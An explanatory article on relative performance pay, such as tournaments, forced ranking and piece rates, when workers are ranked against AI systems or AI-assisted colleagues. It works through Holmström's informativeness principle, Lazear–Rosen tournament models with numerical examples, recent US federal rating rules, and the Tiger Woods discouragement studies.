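# Relative performance pay when workers are compared with AI

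## How does relative performance pay work, and how does AI enter the comparison?

Relative performance pay ties a worker's pay, bonus or promotion to how their results compare with those of others. Examples include sales contests, promotion races and rating systems with a limited number of top grades. Economists have studied such schemes since the early 1980s, almost always assuming that everyone in the comparison is human and works unaided. That assumption is becoming less accurate, because AI systems now answer customers, write code and draft documents beside people whom employers rank, and many of those people use AI for part of their own work. Whether workers try harder, give up, undercut one another or quietly agree to slow down depends on the pay scheme and on how AI enters the comparison.

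### The pay schemes

In an invented example, a customer support team has ten agents. In an ordinary month, one of them, Ana, resolves 420 customer requests, or tickets. Her nine colleagues average 400, and she ranks fourth on the team. The next month, a faulty software update makes every ticket slower to resolve, and each agent finishes 100 fewer tickets while working as hard as before. Economists use the term "common shock" for luck that raises or lowers everyone's results together.

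The employer could pay a piece rate, which is an amount for each unit a worker produces, regardless of what others produce. At $2 a ticket, Ana earns a bonus of $840 in the ordinary month and $640 in the bad one. The employer could instead give each agent $800, plus or minus $2 for every ticket above or below the average of the other nine. Ana then earns $840 in both months, because she is 20 tickets above that average each time.

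A tournament awards fixed prizes based only on the order of finish. Suppose the company offers four bonuses of $2,000. Ana receives one whether she beats the fifth-placed agent by one ticket or by fifty. The prize spread, the difference in reward between winning and losing, is $2,000. How hard an agent tries depends on that spread and on how much working harder raises the chance of finishing in the top four.

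Forced ranking, also called forced distribution or stack ranking, limits the share of workers who may receive each grade. For example, the company might let Ana's manager rate no more than two of the ten workers "outstanding". Forced ranking resembles a tournament, but the order often depends on a manager's judgment, and the grade may affect pay only later, through decisions on raises, promotions and dismissals.

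Team pay rises with the whole team's output. If every agent receives 20 cents for each ticket the team resolves, Ana's bonus is $804 in the ordinary month and $604 in the bad one.

| Scheme | Ana's bonus, ordinary month | Ana's bonus, bad month | Effect on Ana of ten more tickets of her own | Effect on Ana of ten more tickets by one colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $840 | $640 | +$20 | None |
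| Relative pay by margin | $840 | $840 | +$20 | −$2.22 |
| Tournament | $2,000 | $2,000 | None, but her place is safer | None, or −$2,000 if the colleague overtakes her |
| Team pay | $804 | $604 | +$2 | +$2 |

The last column shows how each scheme affects the incentive to cooperate. If Ana helps a colleague through ten difficult tickets, she gains $2 under team pay and loses $2.22 under relative pay by margin. In the tournament, she could lose the whole bonus. But team pay gives Ana only a tenth as much for her own extra tickets as the piece rate would, so she has less reason to resolve them.

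### Why employers compare workers

One of the three classic reasons for comparing workers is to remove common shocks from their pay. The faulty update, for example, costs Ana $200 under the piece rate and nothing under either relative scheme. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, credits the formal argument to the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed in 1982 that colleagues' output is useful in setting pay to the extent that it filters out shared luck.

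Ranking workers can also be easier than measuring their exact output, and a tournament requires only the ranking. Tickets are easy to count, but much support work has no natural unit. A supervisor who listens to two calls with angry customers can often tell which agent did better without being able to score either call.

Finally, fixed prizes commit the employer to pay. If the company promises a bonus for "good service" and its own managers decide what counts as good, it saves money by judging harshly. If it promises four $2,000 bonuses instead, it owes $8,000 whoever wins, so judging harshly saves nothing. The agents can also check that it paid all four.

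### The return of forced ranking

Employers have changed their minds about these trade-offs more than once. Jack Welch popularized stack ranking at General Electric in the 1980s, traditionally with 20% of employees in the top tier, 70% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. According to Yildirim, General Electric, Microsoft and Adobe had all moved away from relative rankings by the mid-2010s. Part of the trouble was that having strong colleagues could hurt an employee's own ranking. The journalist Kurt Eichenwald reported in 2012 that at Microsoft "superstars did everything they could to avoid working alongside other top-notch developers". Microsoft's replacement system considered what employees contributed to the success of others.

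Since 2022, Google, Meta and Amazon have instead strengthened relative ratings to raise performance standards and manage labor costs. These examples cover a handful of famous companies, mostly in technology, and come largely from the press. They show that some large employers favor forced ranking again, but not what share of employers use it.

Yildirim uses a mathematical model to explain why neither approach is always better. In the model, employees earn fixed wages and work hard so that the labor market will think they are talented. When Ana's colleagues do well, their results suggest that she is talented too, since the same company hired and trained them all. But they also make her own good result weaker evidence of effort. If each employee's prospective employers see only that employee's rating, relative ratings work better when individual output is a precise signal, and team-based ratings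 work better when it is noisy. If Ana's effort raises her colleagues' results, the best rating gives her more credit for them. If employees instead compete for something scarce, such as the easy tickets, the case for relative ratings is stronger.

The US federal government has also turned towards forced ranking. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for the civil service, had long prohibited it, but in September 2025 it lifted the ban for the Senior Executive Service, the highest-ranking career executives. OPM gave inflated ratings as its reason. In 2023, 96% of these executives received top ratings and less than 1% scored below "fully successful", according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025).

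The change reached the wider civil service in 2026. In *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*, OPM director Kupor (2026) announced that from August 6 the ban would no longer apply to employees on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, or those on prevailing-rate pay. The new regulations let OPM require and enforce a standardized distribution of ratings across agencies. They also stop employees from challenging a rating through grievance procedures. The General Schedule covers most of the federal workforce of 2 million, according to E&E News' *Trump admin plans to limit high marks for feds*.

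The final rule allows caps only on the top two rating levels and sets no percentages, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*. Before the rule was final, critics warned that more employees would be put on improvement plans or dismissed. The final rule eases that concern somewhat, because a cap on high ratings moves people out of the top levels but does not by itself require anyone to fail. Still, federal ratings affect promotions, awards, discipline and retention, so a scarce top rating is valuable.

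Early reports describe problems much like Microsoft's. *‘A rushed and complicated system’* (Heckman, 2026) describes managers playing a numbers game and a risk that the limits will pit teammates against each other. *IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a division of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, warned staff against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they get lower ratings this year. That warning is evidence of what managers fear, but it does not measure anyone's effort. In *‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026), a whistleblower alleges that US Citizenship and Immigration Services imposed a forced distribution in 2025, months before the government lifted the ban.

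These rules, which are unrelated to AI, increase the number of people whose grades can depend on their colleagues' results, as some of those colleagues are starting to work with AI.

### Three routes for AI

Suppose the support company adds an AI system, or "AI rival", to the team's leaderboard as an eleventh contestant. If the AI rival resolves more tickets than Ana, she drops from fourth to fifth and loses $2,000. The company also no longer promises a fixed $8,000 in bonuses. If the AI rival takes one of the top four places and the company pays nothing for that place, the total falls to $6,000, so the company profits from a strong AI rival or from sending it the easy tickets. The company could restore the promise by reserving all four bonuses for people, but then the AI rival's rank would no longer affect anybody's pay.

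With an AI benchmark, the company judges people against the system's output. It might pay $2,000 to every agent who resolves at least as many tickets as the system does. All ten agents could pass, or none, so the company's bill can now be anything from zero to $20,000. Ana loses nothing when a colleague improves, so the agents no longer compete with each other, although each still faces a relative standard. The company also controls that standard, because it decides when to upgrade the software.

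Alternatively, the contestants may all be human, but some of them work with AI. An AI-assisted colleague is a person in the comparison group who uses AI to produce part of their output. For example, two agents ranked just below Ana might start using a tool that drafts replies, and each might then resolve 60 more tickets a month. Ana would fall from fourth to sixth and out of the prizes even though her own work hadn't changed, and the leaderboard might not show why.

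An AI system that only grades people, for instance by scoring recordings of their calls, is a different case because it produces no work to compare with theirs.

### Where the three routes already exist

The closest documented example of an AI rival comes from call centers. Calabrio sells software for managing them, and its *Compare the performance of human and virtual agents* describes a screen that shows human and bot agents side by side, with evaluation scores, customer sentiment, time per contact and the topics customers raise. The company also offers a common scoring framework for conversations handled by a person, an AI agent or both. Calabrio's *Industry Best Practice Scorecard Templates* (2026) reports that humans and AI work together in 85.6% of contact centers, though this is a vendor's figure from promotional material.

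An employer with this software has most of what it would need to rank Ana against a bot. But showing them on the same screen is not in itself relative performance pay, since a manager might use the comparison only to decide which topics the bot should handle. Employers appear to rarely rank employees explicitly against an AI system for pay or promotion, and clear public examples of an AI benchmark are just as hard to find. Companies seldom publish their bonus formulas, so some cases may be unreported. For now, claims about effort under these two routes rest mostly on models, laboratory experiments and analogies with human rivals.

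AI-assisted colleagues are much easier to find. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. First-time use rose significantly, but 31% of the queries were repeated or off-task, and the company later halved the target. Counting everyone who opens an AI tool as an AI-assisted worker would therefore be misleading. Gong and colleagues add that firms increasingly count AI use itself in performance evaluations.

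The systems behind these tools have improved quickly. In March 2025 the evaluation organization METR estimated that the best models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their capabilities in this work are becoming harder to measure. Both findings concern technical work, so they are more relevant to a programmer who might be compared with AI than to Ana.

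Use at work has spread less evenly. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 16% of US employees surveyed in August used AI daily in their role, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. A team of ten that mirrored the US workforce would have about three frequent users, two occasional users and five people who rarely or never use AI. Real teams differ a lot from that average. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

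*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. In May, 65% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity. Both findings are self-reports, and neither measures how much of an advantage a frequent user has over a colleague in the same ranking. Manager support may be one source of unequal advantage. In organizations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager actively supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to be frequent users. If that support leads people to use AI, a company that ranks employees across several teams will partly be measuring how much their managers support AI.

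## When does an AI's output reveal anything about a worker's effort?

An employer can count the tickets Ana resolves but cannot see how hard she worked. Her colleagues' results help the employer judge her effort because common shocks, such as a faulty update, affect them too. An AI system's output can help in the same way only if it responds to the same events as Ana's. Economists developed this theory for human workers, and applying it to AI still mostly means reasoning from their models.

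### The informativeness principle

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) proved that basing pay on a measure besides the worker's own output improves the contract if and only if that measure adds information about what the worker did, given the output the employer already sees. This result is called the informativeness principle.

In symbols, let x be the worker's output, y the extra measure and a the worker's effort. The measure is worthless when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

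f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in h, which does not contain y. An employer that knows x therefore learns nothing more about effort from y.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine can also fail because of a part he has no control over. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if that part caused the failure. Knowing that the part failed makes a short running time weaker evidence of carelessness, even though the part reveals nothing about him directly.

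A colleague's output works in the same way. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explained that a measure can be informative either because it reflects effort directly or because it reveals the outside factors that affected output. A supervisor who listens to Ana's calls gets direct evidence of her effort, while her colleagues' ticket counts reveal outside factors. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which covers filtering out shared luck, Holmström concluded that competition between workers is valuable only as a way to extract information.

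Ana's output already depends on things she does not control. Subtracting something that varies with them leaves a measure that depends more on her. This is Holmström's answer to the general complaint that pay shouldn't depend on things a worker does not control. If Ana made that complaint about being compared with an AI system, the answer would hold only if the AI's output varied with the things that affect hers.

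The benchmark for a worker's performance can be something other than a person. Gibbons and Murphy (1989), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, found that chief executives' pay rose with their own firm's performance but fell with the performance of their industry and the stock market, other things equal. The market as a whole seemed to matter more than the industry. A market index can help show which part of a firm's result was luck, even though the index doesn't measure the effort of a competing worker.

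### How much weight should the comparison get?

Suppose the support company measures output in blocks of 20 tickets. A common shock with variance 4 affects everyone, and in a typical month it moves Ana's count by about 40 tickets. Her own luck has variance 1 and moves her count by about 20 tickets. The two are independent, so their variances add, and with no comparison the noise in her measured performance has variance 5.

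If the company subtracts a colleague's output from Ana's, the common shock cancels, but the colleague's own luck, also with variance 1, enters Ana's result. The variance of the noise falls to 1 + 1 = 2.

The company can do slightly better by subtracting only part of the colleague's output. If it subtracts a share w, the remaining noise is:

Var(Ana) − 2w · Cov(Ana, colleague) + w² · Var(colleague)

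This is a U-shaped curve in w. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

best w = Cov(Ana, colleague) ÷ Var(colleague)

The covariance measures how much the noise in the two outputs moves together. Here it equals the variance of the common shock, 4, and the colleague's total noise variance is 5. The best weight is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, which leaves a noise variance of 5 − 4²/5 = 1.8.

The same formula applies to an AI, with very different results depending on how the shock affects it.

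| What the company compares Ana with | Covariance | Noise after subtracting all of it | Best weight | Noise at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5 | – | 5 |
| A human colleague with own luck of 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| An AI that the shock does not affect, with own noise of 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| An AI that the shock affects fully, with own noise of 0.1 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| An AI that moves half as much in the opposite direction, with own noise of 1 | −2 | 11 | −1 | 3 |

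Subtracting the output of the unaffected AI is worse than making no comparison, because it removes none of Ana's luck and adds the AI's. The AI that the shock affects fully is a better comparison than the human colleague. When the AI moves in the opposite direction, subtraction increases the shock's effect by half, which multiplies its variance by 2.25, to 9. The two sources of individual noise add 2, for a total variance of 11.

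This last AI is still informative. Its best weight is −1, so the company should add its output to Ana's and pay her more when the AI does well, because the AI does well in the months when she has bad luck. A leaderboard can't do that, since it only ranks one output against the other. Holmström warned that an informative measure may not improve pay if the employer has limited itself to a simple kind of contract, and a ranking is one such contract. In this example, subtracting all of another output from Ana's reduces noise only if the best weight is above one half.

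Noise matters because most people dislike risk, so an employer must either compensate them for it or tie pay less closely to results. In a standard version of the model, the best share of each extra dollar of output to pay the worker is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5V), where V is the noise and 0.5 reflects the worker's dislike of risk and cost of effort. Ana should get 29 cents of each extra dollar with no comparison, 53 cents when compared with the human colleague at the best weight, and 65 cents when compared with the AI that the shock affects fully. If the company subtracts the output of the AI that moves the opposite way, her share falls to 15 cents. In this model, effort is proportional to that share.

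Noise also weakens incentives in tournaments. If Ana and her rival are evenly matched and luck follows a bell curve, two extra tickets raise her chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points against the human colleague but only 1.6 points against the unaffected AI.

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of the theory by Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), shows that the argument holds even when workers don't mind risk, if employers cannot fine them for bad results. In the survey's model, each worker either succeeds or fails. Relative pay is best when shared luck makes workers tend to succeed or fail together, and collective pay is best when luck tends to make one succeed while the other fails. If their results are independent, the employer can base each worker's pay on that worker's result alone.

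In an invented example, Ana meets her monthly goal 60% of the time if she works hard and 40% of the time if she doesn't, while an AI always has a 60% chance of meeting its own goal. Shared luck makes them both succeed 10 percentage points more often than if their results were independent. Ana then succeeds while the AI fails in 14% of months if she works hard and 6% if she doesn't, and they both succeed in 46% and 34% of months. Hard work makes succeeding alone more than twice as likely but joint success only about a third more likely, so succeeding alone is much better evidence of effort and should earn the bonus. If luck instead made joint success 10 points less common than under independence, Ana would succeed alone in 34% of months with hard work and 26% without it. They would both succeed in 26% and 14% of months, so joint success would be the better evidence.

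Ivars (2026), in *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, finds the same pattern for managers at two competing firms and shows that a stronger correlation, positive or negative, makes effort cheaper to induce. An employer choosing an AI for comparison should therefore worry most about one whose results are uncorrelated with its workers' luck.

### When does the same luck affect people and AI?

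An outage can produce any of the cases in the table. If the customer database goes down, neither Ana nor the AI can look up an account, and both counts fall. If only the screen that people use is slow, and the AI reads the database directly, only Ana's count falls. If the AI's own servers fail, its tickets go to the human agents. Ana might then resolve more tickets than usual while the AI resolves almost none, and subtracting the AI's output from hers would reward her twice for the same good luck.

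Whether seasonal demand affects a worker and an AI in the same way depends on what limits their output. In sales, a weak season leaves both people and AI with fewer customers, so an AI's sales can be a good measure of the market. In customer support, a holiday rush may tire Ana and leave her less time for difficult tickets, while an AI with spare computing capacity works at its usual speed.

Hard cases are a useful common shock when they are hard for the worker and the AI for the same reasons. A product fault that customers can't describe clearly will probably slow down both Ana and the AI. A month of very long contracts might slow Ana but hardly affect the AI, and a month of tickets that require phone calls to a warehouse might do the reverse. If the mix of work shifts between these two kinds of task, Ana's results and the AI's will move in opposite directions.

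The company's own decisions can have the same effect. If it sends simple tickets to the AI and the rest to people, a month with unusually many simple tickets raises the AI's count and leaves Ana with fewer tickets to resolve.

The AI can be a useful comparison even if a shock affects it much less than it affects Ana. If the AI's own noise is 1, subtracting all its output reduces the noise in Ana's pay as long as the shock moves the AI's output in the same direction as hers and at least 13% as much. But this assumes that her effort doesn't affect the AI's output. If Ana writes help pages that the AI uses, her work raises its output, and subtracting that output penalizes her for it. Fleckinger and colleagues find that when one worker's effort improves another's results, collective pay is better, even if the workers share no common luck.

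### The case for an AI benchmark

An AI benchmark could measure difficulty better than any colleague. Its average level of performance does not weaken it as a measure. If an AI resolves 1,000 more tickets a month than Ana in all conditions, the company can add a fixed amount to her pay, and the difference between their outputs remains just as informative. (A large gap matters much more in a tournament, where it can discourage effort.)

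Companies can also run an AI several times and average the results. Suppose random variation in its responses gives a single run a noise variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of ten runs has a noise variance of 0.1, so averaging could turn a mediocre measure into the good one in the table. A colleague can't repeat the month ten times, and their effort can also vary for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work.

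But the company can also compare Ana with her nine colleagues. Holmström notes that when independent results follow a bell curve, their average can contain all the relevant information. If the company subtracts the nine colleagues' average from Ana's result, the noise falls to 1 + 1/9, or 1.11, which is almost as low as the 1.1 it would get with the AI. On a large team of people doing the same work, even a very precise AI adds little if it measures only the common shock.

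The AI's main advantage over colleagues as a comparison is that it can attempt the same tickets as Ana. Her colleagues' results can't show whether her tickets were unusually hard. Suppose her own luck has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from the difficulty of her tickets. If the AI attempts those tickets and their difficulty affects its result as much as hers, subtracting its result removes both the common shock and that 0.6. The remaining noise has a variance of 0.5, with 0.4 from Ana and 0.1 from the AI. Comparing her with colleagues would leave at least the full 1 from her own luck, even on a team of a thousand.

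This also need not be expensive. Holmström showed that an employer can get useful information by investigating only after bad results. The company could run the AI on Ana's tickets only in months when her count falls below a set level, and use the result to decide whether the tickets caused the low count. There is also precedent for judging performance against a calculated standard. According to Fleckinger and colleagues, the UK water regulator, Ofwat, uses statistical models to help set the limits on each company's prices.

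An AI's output helps reveal a worker's effort when people and AI find the same tasks difficult. If the employer gives the AI's output the best weight, the comparison removes a share of the variance in the worker's output caused by luck. That share equals the square of the correlation between the AI's output and the worker's luck, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance and a correlation of 0.5 removes 25%. An employer could estimate the correlation by giving a set of old tasks to both the AI and several people whose effort it has reason to trust. It would need to repeat the test for each kind of work, because an AI's output may closely track how hard people find billing questions but not how hard they find complaints.

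Repeating a task with AI is also easier in some jobs than in others. A programmer's assignment or a document for translation stays the same, but a customer reacts to each reply. Running the AI on Ana's half-finished conversation does not show how the customer would have answered the AI. The company must also prevent the AI from using information that became available later. If the help pages now contain the solution Ana spent two hours finding, the AI's result will make her hardest ticket look easy.

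### Model updates

Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out in *Prizes and incentives* that relative pay adjusts rewards automatically when common conditions change. Comparing workers with AI can also change their rewards when conditions stay the same. Suppose Ana earns $2 for every ticket she resolves above the AI's count, and a software update allows the AI to resolve 60 more tickets a month. She loses $120 a month even though her work and her customers haven't changed.

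In the variance example, unpredictable updates add to the AI's noise. If they add a variance of 2 to the good AI's 0.1, subtracting its output leaves a variance of 3.1, more than the 2 left by a single human colleague. If they add more than 3.9, the company would do better with no comparison. Running the AI ten times doesn't remove this added noise, because every run uses the same new version.

The company can remove much of this noise if it knows when the update happened. It could run the old and new versions on the same tickets and subtract the difference, or keep using the old version for comparisons. But the vendor may withdraw the old version, and a model with no data on this year's products will gradually become a worse measure of how hard they are to support. The company also has to tell workers about the update. If Ana doesn't know that it caused the fall in her bonus, she may conclude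 that her effort no longer affects her bonus.

### When a colleague's success is good news

Removing shared luck is the right aim if Ana works for a bonus. But if she works mainly for her reputation, as in Yildirim's model, subtracting her colleagues' results can backfire.

In *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2024) gives the example of a manager who hires two people with exactly the same ability, though nobody knows how high it is. The manager promises to tell future employers the difference between their results. Neither has any reason to work hard, because subtracting one result from the other removes the ability that both want to demonstrate. In a bonus scheme, that shared ability would be a common shock to filter out, like any other.

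The best rating depends on how much employers already know about each person. In one of Yildirim's numerical examples, two workers' talents have a correlation of 0.5 and their luck is independent. Employers have a fairly good idea of the first worker's talent but know little about the second's. The best rating for the first worker is their own output plus 16% of the second's, while the best rating for the second is their own output minus 8% of the first's. The first worker's own output can do little to change employers' opinion of them, so including a colleague's output in the rating gives them a reason to try. The second worker already has a strong reason to try, and rewarding them for a colleague's success would mainly add noise.

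Yildirim's 2026 paper, which replaces that version, also works out what happens when workers share luck as well as talent. If all workers are alike and each employer sees only one person's rating, the rating should reward colleagues' success when the correlation of their luck is below this threshold:

½ × correlation of talents × (1 − variance of talent ÷ variance of luck)

Suppose the correlation of talents is 0.6 and talent varies half as much as luck. The threshold for the correlation of luck is then 0.15, so her colleagues' success should help Ana if that correlation is 0.1 and count against her if it is 0.3. The result changes again if every employer can see everyone's ratings. When workers' costs of effort are similar, the best public system reveals all the results, and each worker's reputation gains from colleagues' success.

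Yildirim's workers are all human, and their talents are related. An AI system's ability usually has no connection with Ana's, so its success is not evidence that her employer hires talented people. The argument for rewarding her when a colleague does well therefore does not apply to the AI. If the same luck affects Ana and the AI, its success should count against her, and if their results are unrelated, it should not count at all. The exception is an AI that the company trained on the team's own replies, because its success may be partly due to Ana and her colleagues being good at their jobs.

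## How does a strong AI rival change how hard people try?

In a tournament, the strength of an AI rival can determine whether people try at all. Suppose Ana is competing with an AI for a $2,000 bonus. A few more tickets could win it for her if they are nearly tied, but almost certainly won't if the AI is hundreds of tickets ahead, so she may put in less effort. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Theory predicts when it should happen, but the field evidence comes from contests between people.

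### The tournament model

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, introduced the standard model. Two workers compete for a winner's prize W₁ and a loser's prize W₂, and each worker's output is the sum of effort and luck. (In the original, workers choose how much skill to acquire over a career, but the mathematics is the same for effort in a single month.)

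Ana wins if her lead in effort is larger than her rival's advantage in luck. Her chance of winning, P, therefore depends on both workers' effort and on how much luck varies. If an effort of e costs her C(e), her expected reward is:

W₂ + P × (W₁ − W₂) − C(e)

She gets at least the loser's prize whatever happens, so only the prize spread, W₁ − W₂, gives her a reason to try. She should raise her effort until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to her expected winnings:

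marginal cost of effort = prize spread × gain in the chance of winning

For a numerical example, we measure output in blocks of ten tickets above what an agent resolves at a minimal pace, and money in units of $50, so the $2,000 prize spread is 40. We assume that effort e costs e²/2, which makes its marginal cost e. We also assume that each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.54, or about 35 tickets, and that there is no common shock.

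Two equally able people choose the same effort, so luck alone decides who wins. The difference in their luck has a standard deviation of 3.54 × √2, or 5. The standard bell curve has a height of 0.399 at its center, so a little more effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of 0.399 ÷ 5, or 8 percentage points per unit. Multiplying 0.08 by the spread of 40 gives an effort of about 3.2, which means each worker resolves about 32 tickets more than the minimum.

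In this example, doubling the prize spread would double effort, and doubling the standard deviation of luck would halve it. A piece rate of 3.2 per unit of output would produce the same effort as the tournament. Lazear and Rosen prove that this equivalence holds generally for workers who don't mind risk, if employers set both schemes well. They also use the model to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on promotion to president. The prospect of the higher salary motivates everyone who hopes for the job, even though the new president's skills don't triple on the day of the promotion.

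People work harder for tournament prizes, though not always in proportion to the prize. Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019), in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, ran a field experiment in which a tournament prize raised work time and effort by more than 80% compared with no financial incentive. This fits the theory. But a piece rate and a smaller tournament prize produced similar effort to the larger prize, while the theory predicts that a larger prize spread should produce more effort.

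### A rival with a fixed output

If an AI whose output is the same every month replaces Ana's human rival, Ana no longer has to predict how hard her rival will try, because the AI does not respond to prizes. She is competing against a fixed score, so the AI rival is equivalent to an AI benchmark. Lazear and Rosen noted that competing against a fixed standard has the same incentive effects as competing against another player, and that it involves only half the variance in luck, because luck affects only the worker's output.

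Only Ana's luck now affects the result, so the relevant standard deviation is 3.54 instead of 5. In an even contest, extra effort raises her chance of winning at a rate of 0.399 ÷ 3.54, or 11.3 percentage points per unit. Multiplying by 40 gives an effort of 4.5. An AI with an output of 4.5 is therefore an even match for her, and it makes her work about 40% harder than an equal human would.

If the AI's output is higher, Ana needs good luck to win, and a little more effort is less likely to make the difference. Her best effort, e, then solves this equation, where a is the AI's output:

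e = 4.5 × exp(−(a − e)² ÷ 25)

| Ana's rival | Her effort | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| An equally able person | 3.2 | 50% |
| An AI with output 0 | 3.1 | 81% |
| An AI with output 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| An AI with output 6 | 3.55 | 24% |
| An AI with output 7 | 1.15 | 5% |
| An AI with output 10 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

An evenly matched AI makes Ana work harder, but a far stronger one makes her almost stop trying. A very weak AI also reduces her effort slightly, because she can usually beat it easily. An AI draws more effort from Ana than an equal human would until its output reaches about 6.1, but her effort falls by two-thirds as the AI's output rises from 6 to 7. A company whose staff worked harder after it introduced an AI rival therefore could not safely assume that the next software update would make them work harder still.

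Against an evenly matched AI, Ana still wins half the time, but her extra effort makes the work twice as burdensome for her as it was against the human. If the company wanted only the original effort of 3.2, it could use an AI with that output and cut the prize spread from 40 to 28.

A weaker worker also finds it harder to beat a rival whose output is steady. Suppose Ana's rival is a star colleague who produces five more units than she does for the same effort. In the model, both reduce their effort to 1.9, because more effort from either would probably not change the result. The star produces 6.9 on average, and Ana wins 16% of the time, usually when the star has a bad month. If her rival is instead an AI that always produces 6.9, there are no bad months, and Ana's effort falls to 1.2 and her chance of winning to 5%.

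The same AI can affect two colleagues in opposite ways. Suppose one of Ana's colleagues produces three more units than she does for the same effort. An AI with an output of 7 is then as hard for that colleague to beat as an AI with an output of 4 is for Ana. Facing the AI with an output of 7, the colleague puts in an effort of about 4.5, while Ana puts in 1.15. The company would get more effort from its best agents and much less from the rest.

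One remedy is a handicap. Lazear and Rosen show that people of different abilities can compete efficiently if everyone knows their abilities in advance and the rules compensate for the differences. If the company deducted 2.5 from the output of an AI that produces 7, Ana's effort would return to 4.5.

These results depend on luck not affecting the AI and on Ana facing only her own luck. A common shock that affects her but not the AI, or random variation in the AI's output, makes the contest noisier. Extra noise with the same variance as her own luck would cancel the AI's advantage over a human rival, and her effort could not exceed 3.2. In the same equation, lowering a rival's output also raises a worker's chance of winning, so workers have a reason to sabotage rivals.

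### When there is more than one prize

If a company awards several bonuses, people can still compete for the others when an AI wins one. Suppose ten equally able people compete, with the same costs and luck as before and a prize spread of 40 for each bonus. If an AI joins the ranking and is certain to finish first, the people compete with one another for the remaining bonuses.

| Number of bonuses | Effort without the AI | Effort if the AI always takes one |
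|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

With four bonuses, as in Ana's company, losing one to the AI reduces everyone's chance of a bonus from 40% to 30% but reduces effort by only about a tenth. With two bonuses, effort falls by almost 40%, and with one, nobody has any reason to try. With eight, the AI raises effort. Extra effort matters most when the cutoff for a bonus is near the middle of the group, because a small improvement there overtakes the most people. Going from eight bonuses to seven among ten people moves the cutoff closer to the middle.

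How prize money is divided also affects effort. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) describes a model by Stefan Szymanski and Tommaso Valletti in which one strong and two weak players compete for a first and a second prize. As the strong player becomes unbeatable, the weak players behave as if they were competing only with each other for the second prize. Moving money from the second prize to the first therefore makes them try less. A company that lets an AI take first place should put most of its bonus money below first place.

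Penalties for finishing last could also keep people working. In *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last*, Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues (2015) ran a laboratory experiment with groups of three and six people, using a version of the Lazear–Rosen model. Some groups competed for one top prize, some competed to avoid one bottom prize, and some did both. Under that model, all three designs should have produced the same effort. But many participants chose very low effort when there was only a top prize, and almost none did when they could finish last and be penalized. Combining the two produced the most effort, especially in the larger groups.

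All the contestants were human, but the result suggests that forced ranking could keep much of its effect on effort after an AI takes the top place. A strong AI never finishes last, so a person still gets the bottom grade. The result doesn't show whether people would find such a ranking fair or how long they would stay in the job.

### Golfers and skiers

The best-known test of the discouragement effect is *Quitters Never Win* (2011), in which the economist Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport in the early 2000s. Highly skilled golfers took 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Woods played, according to an abstract of an earlier version reproduced in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*. The effect grew when Woods was on a winning streak and disappeared during slumps. Less skilled golfers, who had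 little chance of winning, played about the same with or without him. Brown found no evidence that riskier play explained the worse scores.

Brown estimated that Woods earned about $6 million more between 1999 and 2006 than he would have if his rivals had played as well as usual, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011). She warned sales managers and law firms that hiring a superstar could likewise worsen their other employees' performance. *Golf Lessons* (2009), an article in Kellogg Insight, which Brown's business school publishes, adds that competition may still help when contestants are closely matched.

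The result has not held up well. Babington and colleagues report that Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman challenged it in 2014, after their own earlier work had found a similar pattern. They argued that the effect weakened when they added tournaments missing from Brown's data, and when they allowed for unmeasured conditions that affect everyone in a tournament. For example, if the holes are in difficult positions one week, every golfer scores worse, so a hundred bad scores from that week are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence about Woods.

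Babington and colleagues tried to replicate Brown's study. In their larger sample, highly ranked golfers took 0.7 more strokes in the first round when Woods played, close to the published estimate of 0.6. After they allowed for shared conditions, the difference was only borderline significant. Over whole tournaments they found an increase of 1.1 strokes, but the margin of error ran from about one stroke fewer to about three more. The data are therefore too noisy to establish whether Woods had an effect.

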